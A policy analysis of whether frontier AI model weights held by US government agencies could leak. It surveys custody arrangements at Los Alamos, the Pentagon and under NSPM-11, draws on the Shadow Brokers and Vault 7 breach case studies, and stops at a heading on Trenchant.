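# Would AI model weights held by a government leak? Evidence from intelligence agency breaches

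## How governments come to hold AI model weights

Until recently, the most capable AI models existed only on computers that AI companies own or rent, and worries about theft centred on those companies. Since 2025 the United States government has also run such models on its own classified systems, which requires a copy of the model in or very near a government environment. That copy could leak. The government has a long record of guarding secrets and sometimes losing them, which provides evidence of how such leaks happen. How that evidence applies to model weights depends first on what the government holds, which public documents describe only vaguely.

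### Weights, custody and access

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the weights encode whatever the model can do, and the developer saves them to a file. To answer a question, computers load that file and put the text of the question through a long series of multiplications by the weights. Engineers at many companies could write the software for this step, but the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable, take very expensive computing to produce. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model.

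Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. As long as a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can close a user's account, add a filter against dangerous requests or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects a copy on someone else's machine. Unlike a stolen password, which its owner can change, stolen weights keep working, and their new holder can train them further to remove the developer's restrictions. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Weights files are large, which makes them slower to steal than a document. They also lose value as newer models overtake them, though this helps little in the first year.

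A leak is any event that gives someone unauthorised a usable copy of the weights. This includes theft by a foreign intelligence service, disclosure by an employee, and exposure through a carelessly configured server, whether or not the file appears in public.

Custody of a model means holding a copy of its weights on machines one controls. Access means being able to send the model text and get text back, without receiving the weights. Someone with only access can still collect a great many of the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, but the result is an imitation of the original and usually a weaker one.

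Several parties may share custody of the weights. For example, a developer can supply the model while a cloud company owns the servers and an agency controls the building and the network. Who could copy the file can then be determined only from the contract or the system's access settings. If the developer also keeps its own copy, the one in the government environment is a mirrored copy. Mirroring adds another place from which the weights can leak, while the developer's copy remains as exposed as before.

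### Weights on a government machine

The clearest case of government custody is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its "o-series" models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it.

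In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at the laboratory with armed security, carrying locked metal briefcases that contained the model weights of o3, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. This account comes from Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published almost a year after the delivery. Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 and doesn't name a source for the briefcases. The detail is plausible because, according to Vox, the laboratory's computers form a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. Data enters such an air-gapped network only on physical media or through guarded gateways.

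Official announcements were less explicit. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, put out a very similar release the same day, but referred to "o-series" models without naming o3. In its release, the laboratory did not use the word "weights" or say who owns the copy, who may read the file, whether it is encrypted, or what happens to it when the partnership ends.

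Still, an isolated machine can run a model only if the weights are stored on it, and here the machine belongs to a government laboratory. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, though, so the weights are largely in the custody of company employees at a federal site. The laboratories have some of the tightest physical protection in the country, but also a long history of security lapses.

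According to Keating, scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and the laboratory moved Venado onto a secure network in August for weapons work. If so, the weights were on a machine used for general science for about three months before the classified network protected them. The laboratory's own wording is too vague to confirm this or rule it out.

The number of people who could copy the file is also unknown, and neither Los Alamos nor Vox gives a figure. Los Alamos has around 18,000 employees, and scientists at three laboratories can query the model from their desktop computers. But far fewer people must be able to read the weights themselves, mainly the machine's administrators and perhaps some OpenAI staff.

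Los Alamos may soon hold more copies. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming, and the laboratory planned two further AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for the summer of 2026. Keating did not report which models they would run. If the laboratory installs frontier models on them, each machine is likely to need its own copy. The laboratory's supercomputers now last three to five years, and somebody has to wipe the storage of each one it retires. The o3 weights are now of little value to a thief because OpenAI has released much stronger models, so Venado matters mostly as a precedent for later installations.

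### A model that its vendor runs in a classified cloud

The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, has taken a different approach. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first posted on February 28, describes a "cloud-only" deployment in classified environments. OpenAI runs and can update what it calls the safety stack, which includes classifiers that detect forbidden uses. It puts no models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field, and its engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. In a March 2 update, OpenAI said the department had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and electronic surveillance, would not use the company's services. Serving those agencies would require a new agreement.

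OpenAI wrote this to answer critics who feared domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it published nothing directly about who holds the weights. The word "cloud" does not specify who owns the servers, where they are, or who has administrator rights. The most natural reading is that OpenAI or a cloud company working with it keeps custody of the weights, and the department gets access. But classified questions cannot be sent to a company's ordinary servers, so the weights have to be on hardware inside the classified environment. Even if the vendor controls that hardware, a copy of the weights is on a network whose security depends on the government and its contractors.

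Anthropic has described its classified work in nearly opposite terms to OpenAI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use, and the company challenged the designation in court. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company told a federal appeals court in April it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch". An Associated Press story in Newsday on the same 96-page filing said that Anthropic could not manipulate its model Claude on classified military networks. Both companies had reasons for their emphasis, since OpenAI wanted to show that it could enforce its limits, and Anthropic that it could not interfere with military operations. Taken at face value, though, Anthropic's statement is close to an admission that someone else, either the military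 or a cloud provider, has custody of the deployed copy.

The arrangement grew in May 2026, when the War Department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Level 6, the military's cloud category for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more highly classified data. The department described all eight as frontier AI companies, but several are better known for renting out servers or making chips than for developing models. This suggests that some will host models that others have trained. In that case, a hosting company with its own staff and weaknesses would stand between the developer and the government. The department did not specify in the announcement who will hold the weights, how many copies there will be or who would be responsible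 for a loss.

It reports that more than 1.3 million department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's official AI platform, in five months. These people send prompts, so an insider (someone who misuses or mishandles authorised access) could do a good deal of harm from such an account but could not copy the model's weights unless the system had some further flaw.

### Testing before release

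Governments may also receive models to test them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

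The order uses the word "access" throughout and never "weights". Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The insider-risk requirement would make sense whether agencies held the weights or only queried the model, because a dishonest employee could copy the weights or sell what they learned from testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. Another clause suggests that "access" means only querying. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help provide access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and nobody would expect a rural hospital to receive frontier weights.

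Earlier testing agreements between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the companies Anthropic and OpenAI also provided for "access" to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, mentions these agreements and warns that, under the new order, concentrating "possibly sensitive model details" and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract malicious actors. These details seem to be a model's architecture, its training data and the results of testers' attacks on it. The briefing does not extend the warning to weights, but they would be a much more valuable target, so the warning applies with more force if agencies hold them too.

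The White House's AI framework ought to settle the question. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported in early August that it was supposed to spell out the security and insider-risk terms for government access. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models and that the White House was not making it public. Leaks matter more for closed-source models because their developers have something to lose, whereas anyone can already download an open model's weights.

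Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on August 7 and then sued for it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30, the government responded by withholding all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The exemptions it cited included the one for classified information. The government withheld the pages despite an agreement it had made with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, early November 2026).

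Because of the secrecy, it is also unclear whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner (2026) listed among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. Each additional government with a copy would have its own staff and networks to secure. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argued that the programme is voluntary in name only. His main evidence is that on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither episode involved a demand for weights, but both show that a developer may find it hard to refuse one.

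The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that this could mean use of a company-controlled service, a version of the model inside a government environment, or access for security tests of classified networks. Only the second clearly puts weights in a government setting. Kosiba did not specify which he meant, name the companies in the talks, or disclose whether the agency had received any unreleased model. Citing The New York Times, Defense One added that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

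### What NSPM-11 requires

On June 5, three days after the order, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which bears more directly on custody. It covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The public text does not mention weights either, though it provides for a classified annex.

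Section 2(c) has the strongest language. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under section 2(b), agencies may also deploy models they have customised themselves, and are to share them across the national security agencies where possible. Section 4(f) gave intelligence, defence and energy officials 120 days, until October 3, to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", which are separately protected parts of a network. Section 4(b) calls for a plan for new high-security AI computing facilities.

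The memorandum does not oblige a company to hand over its weights. An agency might satisfy section 2(c) with a contract in which the vendor promises not to interfere, as the phrase about contractual clauses seems to suggest. It might also have a cloud company, rather than the developer, run the servers. But section 2(c) concerns what a vendor is able to do, and a vendor that runs the servers can switch them off even if it has promised not to. The surest remedy is a copy on a machine that the government controls and the vendor cannot reach. This supports a fairly strong inference that the memorandum favours government-held copies.

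Section 2(c) of the memorandum favors the arrangement Anthropic describes for its classified work over the one OpenAI describes. Under the February agreement, OpenAI retains full discretion over its safety stack, and the company has said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Section 2(c) is meant to remove powers of this kind. Anthropic says it has no kill switch, which is almost exactly what the memorandum demands. Agencies also have a practical reason to prefer a system that the company cannot switch off. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a time when the export controls of June 12 hit Anthropic. The government's own policy caused that loss, and a legal restriction might have stopped the agency from using a local copy too. Officials may well still conclude that holding a copy of the weights is more reliable than depending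 on a company's service.

It is less clear whether the exchanges would involve copying model weights. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the exchanges and the computing plan are attempts to close the gap between the models on public sale and those that national security staff can use. An exchange could be a catalogue through which analysts on one network query a model on another without copying the weights, or it could distribute the weights themselves. Classified networks are separate by design, so the straightforward way to make one model usable on several of them is to install it on each. Each network would then have its own copy and its own administrators, and every added installation would be another place to defend.

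The memorandum also gave officials the same 120 days to draw up baseline security practices for AI systems and to form partnerships that help willing companies vet personnel, harden data centres and resist distillation. Its definition of incident response includes "data loss or spillage", so the drafters evidently considered leaks. Agencies' past record can help show how well they carry out such instructions.

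### Evidence on whether such a copy would escape

Government custody of frontier weights is too new to have a useful record of leaks, so any estimate has to rely on evidence about other secrets. Investigations of single cases, such as the loss of hacking tools by the NSA and the CIA, can establish how files left closely guarded networks and how long the agencies took to notice. The security record of Los Alamos and its sister laboratories covers decades, so it can help show whether one custodian learns from its lapses. Auditors have checked whether agencies apply the protections that their own rules require. Staged attacks, in which testers try to break into a federal network with permission, show whether those protections stop a capable intruder and whether anyone notices the intrusion.

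None of this shows how often leaks happen. Estimating that rate requires counting leaks over many years and many custodians, and checking whether the rate fell after the reforms that usually follow a scandal. These counts are too low because they miss undiscovered thefts. The AI companies' own security also matters, since a government copy adds less risk if the company's original was likely to leak anyway. It makes sense to estimate the chance that a government-held copy will leak only after finding the leak rate and comparing the government's security with the companies'.

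## The theft of the NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Some were exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. Others were implants, which an intruder leaves on a machine to keep control of it. Like model weights, these tools were files that were expensive to make and would work for anyone who had a copy, so the case is one of the closest precedents for a leak of weights from an intelligence agency. The public still doesn't know how the files got out, and the government may not know either.

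### The releases and the damage

The group's first release was a sample meant to attract bidders for the rest. Fortune (2016) reported that it contained exploits for firewalls and other equipment made by Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese firm Topsec. The latest files dated from 2013, and some of the tools had the same names as NSA programs in the documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked that year. Security researchers already called the makers of such tools the Equation Group, and generally believed the group was Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit.

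The auction failed. By the end of October it had drawn 69 bids worth just over two bitcoins, about $1,400 at the time, according to Fortune (2016). The group gave away a list of servers that the NSA had allegedly hacked in the 2000s. On January 8, 2017, it posted a directory listing that showed it also had the agency's Windows tools.

The listing gave the NSA and Microsoft some warning. Microsoft cancelled its monthly security update in February and released a larger one in March. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, dates the first round of critical patches to March 14, exactly a month before the group published the exploits. Outsiders speculated that the NSA had told Microsoft which flaws to fix.

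The April 14 release was more than 300 megabytes. Qualys' *ShadowBrokers NSA tool dump* (2017) listed its contents as an implant builder, a set of Windows exploits with software for running them, and scripts for extracting data on SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. One of the exploits was EternalBlue, which takes over a Windows computer through a flaw in its file-sharing service, without the user clicking on anything.

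Many computers were still vulnerable because their owners had not installed the patch. Within two weeks, attackers had infected more than 200,000 machines with the leaked tools. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. NotPetya followed on June 27, beginning in Ukraine and spreading abroad, with EternalBlue as one of several ways it moved between machines. Abdollah and Tucker (2019) reported for the Associated Press, in *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up*, that the US government believed North Korea and Russia had relied on the stolen tools for global attacks of this kind.

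Estimates of the damage are rough. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put it at billions of dollars for each attack, while Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's at hundreds of millions. The estimates may differ because they include different amounts of lost business. Some of the harm would have happened without the leak, since NotPetya had other ways to spread.

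The NSA lost secrets as well as tools. SentinelOne's *fast16*, published in 2026, describes a sabotage program from 2005 that researchers identified partly because its file name appears in a text file from the April 2017 release. Microsoft could fix the flaws and make the exploits useless against updated computers, but a government whose model weights leaked would have no such remedy.

### How the tools may have got out

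The best-sourced account involves a simple mistake. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) cited four people with direct knowledge of the investigation. They said it was focusing on the theory that an NSA employee or contractor had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them. The person admitted the error soon afterwards and later left the agency for other reasons. The officials in charge discounted both a leaker like Snowden and a break-in at NSA headquarters, but investigators had not ruled out that the person had exposed the tools on purpose.

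The timing fits the 2013 dates on the files. If the account is right, the NSA knew almost at once that it had exposed the tools, but took about three years to learn that someone had copied them. That three-year delay is the detection lag, the time between a leak and the custodian learning of it. After the mistake, the agency adjusted its sensors to spot anyone else using the tools. The sensors detected no foreign spies or criminals using them on US or allied targets, so the NSA did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers.

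That was weak evidence that the tools were safe, because a thief who studied them or held them in reserve would not have set off the sensors. This problem would be worse for model weights, because a foreign agency could run a stolen model entirely inside its own data centre, where the original custodian has no sensors.

But the theory is a weaker explanation for the material released in April 2017, seven months after Reuters published its story. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) wrote that the common guess for the source was an external staging server, a computer outside the agency from which its operators launch attacks. A month later, in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, Schneier (2017) judged that the releases differed so much that they probably came from several sources within the NSA.

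The banking files support that view. In *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a case summary for a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, De Tomas Colatin notes that the leak included the working directory of an NSA analyst who was breaking into the SWIFT network. Operators need exploits on a staging server, but they have little reason to keep an analyst's working files there. Such files are more likely to come from a workstation, an internal server or a copy somebody took home.

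An insider could have collected all of this. Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017) reported that people within the NSA still suspected an insider in November 2017, more than a year after officials told Reuters that they discounted the idea. The suspicion was plausible, since an insider took the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published as Vault 7 in 2017. But it is not evidence against any particular person, and Schneier thought a whistleblower was unlikely.

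Schneier suspected a foreign government. He could think of only two countries able and willing to do this, Russia and China, and China was then trying to improve relations with the United States. But he saw a problem with the Russian theory too, since the tools were worth far more to a spy agency if they stayed secret. Russia may have wanted to warn the Obama administration against retaliating for the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, which would explain why it published the tools but not how it got them. A foreign service could have found them on a staging server, recruited an insider or broken into an employee's home computer.

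### Files kept at home

Two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared, federal agents raided the house of Harold Martin, a Booz Allen Hamilton contractor at the NSA. Abdollah and Tucker report that he had about 50 terabytes of material, dating from 1996 to 2016, in his home, his car and an unlocked shed. It included top-secret emails and handwritten notes on the NSA's classified computer systems. Martin's lawyers called him a compulsive hoarder. In July 2019, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for keeping national defence information, some of which he had taken two decades earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

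Some evidence seemed to link Martin to the leak. Investigators said that a Twitter account they believed to be his sent a message hours before the Shadow Brokers advertised the stolen files, asking for a meeting and adding "shelf life, three weeks". They also alleged that he would have had access to the same information, and Sophos reported that he held much of what the group published. The message reportedly went to Kaspersky Lab, a security company in Moscow, which alerted the US government. If so, a foreign company helped to expose a hoard that the NSA's monitoring had missed for years.

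But prosecutors never charged Martin with disclosing anything, and officials never found proof that he had shared the material, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). The Shadow Brokers also kept publishing after his arrest, so he was probably not the group's only member. The leaked files could still have come from his computers, because someone who had copied them before his arrest could have kept publishing them. Investigators thought that hackers might have broken into his machines.

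Nghia Pho's case comes closer to a demonstrated leak. Pho became a developer in the NSA's hacking unit in 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Willful Retention of National Defense Information*. Between 2010 and 2015, he took classified files home. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) says that hackers got into his home computer on October 4, 2014, after he installed what appeared to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. It also says that Russian state-sponsored hackers took NSA tools from the computer. Kaspersky, whose antivirus software was running on the computer, confirmed that the software had found the files and said that a third party had hacked the computer.

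A judge sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison. A senior Justice Department official said Pho's conduct had put intelligence capabilities at risk, "rendering some of them unusable" (UPI, 2018). This suggests the agency had to abandon some tools whether or not the Shadow Brokers ever had them.

The dates are consistent with Pho's computer being the Shadow Brokers' source. emptywheel's *On the Timing of the Nghia Hoang Pho Plea* (2017) argued that the source might have been Pho, or Pho and Martin together, and that the government may have realized this only after Martin began to cooperate. The argument rests on the timing of court filings, so it is mostly conjecture. As with the staging server, it is also unclear whether Pho's and Martin's collections would account for everything the group had. Pho, like Martin, admitted only to keeping classified material.

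Nobody has publicly linked a named person to the Shadow Brokers with evidence that would stand up in court. Abdollah and Tucker reported that, as of July 2019, the authorities had not publicly linked anyone to the group or said whether they suspected insiders, Russian intelligence or someone else. Prosecutors have announced no charges over the theft since then.

Whoever the Shadow Brokers were, the two home collections are relevant to whether model weights would leak. Both men took material out of a highly secure agency for years, and the controls that the NSA tightened after Snowden's 2013 leak did not promptly stop either of them. Martin's collection also suggests that the size of a weights file would not necessarily deter a patient insider. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, a small fraction of the 50 terabytes that agents found in Maryland.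 However, Martin accumulated that material over many years, and a model loses much of its value within a year or two. Both men also worked with the sort of files they took, whereas most users of a government model could not open its weights.

### Tools in Chinese hands before the leak

At least two Chinese hacking groups had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye* traced one case to March 31, 2016, when a group the company calls Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong. The group's software installed a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor that the Shadow Brokers released more than a year later. An hour after the first attack, the group used the software against an educational institution in Belgium.

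Buckeye's copy of the backdoor differed from the leaked one. It worked on newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the original developers might have added. This suggests that Buckeye got the backdoor independently of the Shadow Brokers, perhaps from a more recent NSA operation.

Symantec suggested that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Symantec found less evidence that Buckeye stole them from a poorly secured server or that a rogue insider leaked them. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for managing such tools, so it apparently had only a few of them. Taking control of a computer required knowing how its memory was laid out, and Buckeye learned this by exploiting a different flaw from the ones the NSA's exploits used. It would have had less need to do so if it had stolen the NSA's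 complete toolkit.

Buckeye might have independently discovered a flaw that the NSA also used, but that would hardly explain how it got the NSA's own backdoor. The best explanation is that Buckeye captured the backdoor while the NSA was using it, though CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, treated the route as unknown. Symantec said it had never before seen attackers recover unknown tools used against them and then use them against others, according to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*.

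Itkin and Cohen found an earlier case with stronger evidence of copying. Jian is an exploit that gives an intruder already inside a Windows computer full control over it. A Chinese group known as APT31 used Jian until the defence company Lockheed Martin caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it used in March 2017. Jian turned out to be a copy of EpMe, an NSA exploit from 2013 that was part of the April 2017 leak. The core of the copy has a compilation date of October 27, 2014, almost two and a half years before that leak.

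Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so the researchers looked for similarities that exploiting the flaw did not require. Both exploits arrange a set of forged objects in memory almost identically. They also share arbitrary choices, including a window named "h" and a two-character string that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Every NSA exploit the researchers had analysed, going back to 2008, used the name "h" when it needed a window.

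Errors in Jian show that APT31 copied the NSA's exploit, not the reverse. Jian has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's version contains such code only because it shares a module with another exploit that does work on Windows 2000. APT31's developers also broke part of the program by changing some of the numbering, and left a debugging message that misdescribes the flaw. They evidently copied code they did not fully understand, which almost rules out independent discovery.

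It is harder to tell how APT31 got the files. Itkin and Cohen suggest that the group could have captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, during an NSA attack on someone else's network that APT31 was also watching, or by attacking the NSA's own infrastructure. Only the last would be theft in the ordinary sense, though the study's subtitle uses the word "stole".

Capture from live use seems somewhat more likely. This type of exploit has to run on the target's computer, so the NSA puts a copy there whenever it uses one. However, APT31 had versions for both 32-bit and 64-bit computers, and a single machine would normally need only one. The group may have captured copies from more than one NSA operation, or found a server that held both versions.

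Either way, the public learned of these losses years later. Symantec published its findings three years after Buckeye's first known attack, and Itkin and Cohen identified Jian's origin more than six years after APT31 made the copy. The NSA may have known sooner, but it has not said so. If nobody had caught the copies in use, the NSA might never have learned of either theft.

### Loss from storage and loss through use

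To use an exploit, the NSA has to send it to someone else's computer, where the target may record the traffic or recover the file. Model weights stay on the server while people use the model. The closest equivalent to capturing an exploit is distillation, which produces only an imitation of the model. Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar should therefore have almost no effect on an estimate of how often stored weights would leak, and Jian should have only slightly more.

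The mistake that Reuters described falls in between. An operation required the tools to be on a remote computer, but they leaked because somebody left them there. Weights could also spend time on a less protected machine while staff deliver, install or test them, as they may have at Los Alamos before the Venado supercomputer moved to a classified network. Weights on military hardware in the field would be even more exposed, since an enemy could capture the hardware. OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon excludes such deployments, but other contracts may not.

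Martin's and Pho's collections are better evidence about weights, because neither man needed to use the files against a target to remove them. However, it is unclear how many leaks to count. The theft from Pho's computer and the Shadow Brokers' public release were one leak if the group got everything from that computer, but there were three leaks if the group had two other sources. Martin's collection adds another only if someone copied it, and investigators never showed that anyone did.

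## Hacking tools taken by insiders at the CIA and at a contractor

Courts have convicted the people who took two other sets of hacking tools, though nobody has proved who took the NSA's. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied his unit's collection in 2016, and WikiLeaks published parts of it the next year under the name Vault 7. Peter Williams, an executive at a company that makes exploits for the United States and its allies, sold eight of its products to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025. Trial evidence, a guilty plea and the CIA's report on its own mistakes show how these files were taken, which nobody can trace for the NSA files that the Shadow Brokers released.

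### The theft from the CIA's development network

Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which hacks foreign governments and terrorist organisations. Its programmers built their tools on a network called DevLAN, separate from the agency's main office network. DevLAN included Stash, a store of source code; Confluence, a site where staff shared guides and notes; and the "Gold" folder, which held the final version of every tool.

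Prosecutors summarised the trial evidence in the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. Schulte for a time helped administer a server that the programmers used. In March 2016, after disputes between Schulte and another developer, the centre moved him to a different branch. The next month, he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had left. The centre noticed, warned him, and ordered administrator rights transferred from the developers to another division. In the *Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020), Patrick Leedom, a government witness, said that Confluence got a new administrative password and a new login key on April 16.

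But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his rights, and the session still worked. On April 20, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the centre's archives of tools. He then put the network back in its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer, and on May 5 he wiped its drives.

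WikiLeaks started publishing 321 days after the copying, on March 7, 2017, and had put out 26 releases by November. The FBI interviewed Schulte and searched his apartment within weeks, but convicting him of the theft took more than five years. In March 2020, the first jury found him guilty of lying to the FBI and contempt of court but could not agree on the most serious charges, as TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor* reported. In July 2022, a second jury convicted him on eight counts over the theft and the disclosure.

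On February 1, 2024, Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, called this the longest sentence so far for disclosing national defence information, apart from traditional spying for another state. The 40 years also cover a conviction for possessing images of child sexual abuse, so the penalty for the leak alone was somewhat shorter. Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage," Furman said, according to Fortune (2024).

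### The controls that failed

The CIA finished its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* in October 2017, before prosecutors had charged anyone with the theft, and Senator Ron Wyden released a heavily redacted copy in 2020. The report called the centre's day-to-day security "woefully lax" and blamed a culture that had put building cyber weapons ahead of protecting them. The table matches the failures listed in the report to the account that later came out in court.

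| Failure on DevLAN or in the agency | Step of the theft that it helped |
|---|---|
| Managers, medical staff, security officers and counterintelligence officers did not combine what they knew about risky employees | Schulte kept his place on the network after a dispute and a warning |
| Users shared administrator passwords | The centre had trouble cutting off one person's powers |
| Most of the tools had no compartments between them | A single break-in reached the work of the whole centre |
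| Old data stayed available to users indefinitely | The archives held years of past work |
| The network had no effective control of removable media | Schulte could take the copy home |
| The network had no monitoring of users and only weak auditing of servers | Nobody saw the copying, and Schulte could delete the traces |

Shared passwords are the hardest of these to connect to the theft. Prosecutors said Schulte used a session he had opened with his own rights, so he may not have needed anyone else's password. But when many people know a password, an organisation can shut out one of them only by changing it for everybody. Even then, the new password does not necessarily end a session that is already open. The centre began removing Schulte's rights before the theft but did not finish.

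The link to removable media is also partly an inference. Prosecutors did not explain in their summary how the files got from the office to Schulte's home, but he sent them to WikiLeaks from there, so he almost certainly carried them out on portable storage.

Monitoring would probably have made the most difference. The CIA concluded that monitoring users and auditing servers properly could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. A server's administrator can delete logs that are stored only on that server. If the centre had sent copies to a machine that other staff controlled, Schulte's deletions would have been a warning.

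None of this broke the CIA's rules at the time, as DevLAN had passed the agency's certification and met all of its requirements. The CIA had secured its main office network early, but it let the units running specialised networks, or "mission systems", largely decide how to police themselves. Investigators wrote that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in the government.

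A government computer that runs a frontier model may well be a specialised system of this kind, bought quickly for a pressing need and managed by the people who use it. Official approval of such a system would not be strong evidence that the weights are safe, because the approval might not require monitoring of the administrators, as DevLAN's did not.

### How much the CIA lost

The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. Investigators admitted that they were making "educated assumptions" about the size and timing of the loss, in part because nobody had effectively monitored or audited the network. Without a reliable record of what each user had opened and copied, they had to reason from what WikiLeaks published and what a thief could have reached.

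WikiLeaks had by then published user guides, training guides and a limited amount of source code, all from Stash and Confluence. The CIA judged that WikiLeaks had everything in those two stores. It also believed, though with only moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. Another reason was that WikiLeaks had been publishing older code from Stash even though Gold had newer versions that were easier to use. Gold alone is too small to explain the gap between the two estimates, so the higher estimate presumably includes most of what the thief could access.

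If the task force was right, Schulte had administrator powers but left behind Gold, a collection about as large as a frontier model's weights. That is mildly reassuring, but it is unclear whether he left it because of its size or its extra protection. Someone who wanted a model's weights would also plan for the file's size from the start, whereas Schulte could get plenty of damaging material without taking Gold.

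The task force concluded that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state, which would have had no reason to publish it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems. The 321 days the agency took to detect the theft therefore reflect how long WikiLeaks waited to publish, and are a poor measure of how quickly the CIA could discover a theft on its own.

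### The sale of Trenchant's exploits

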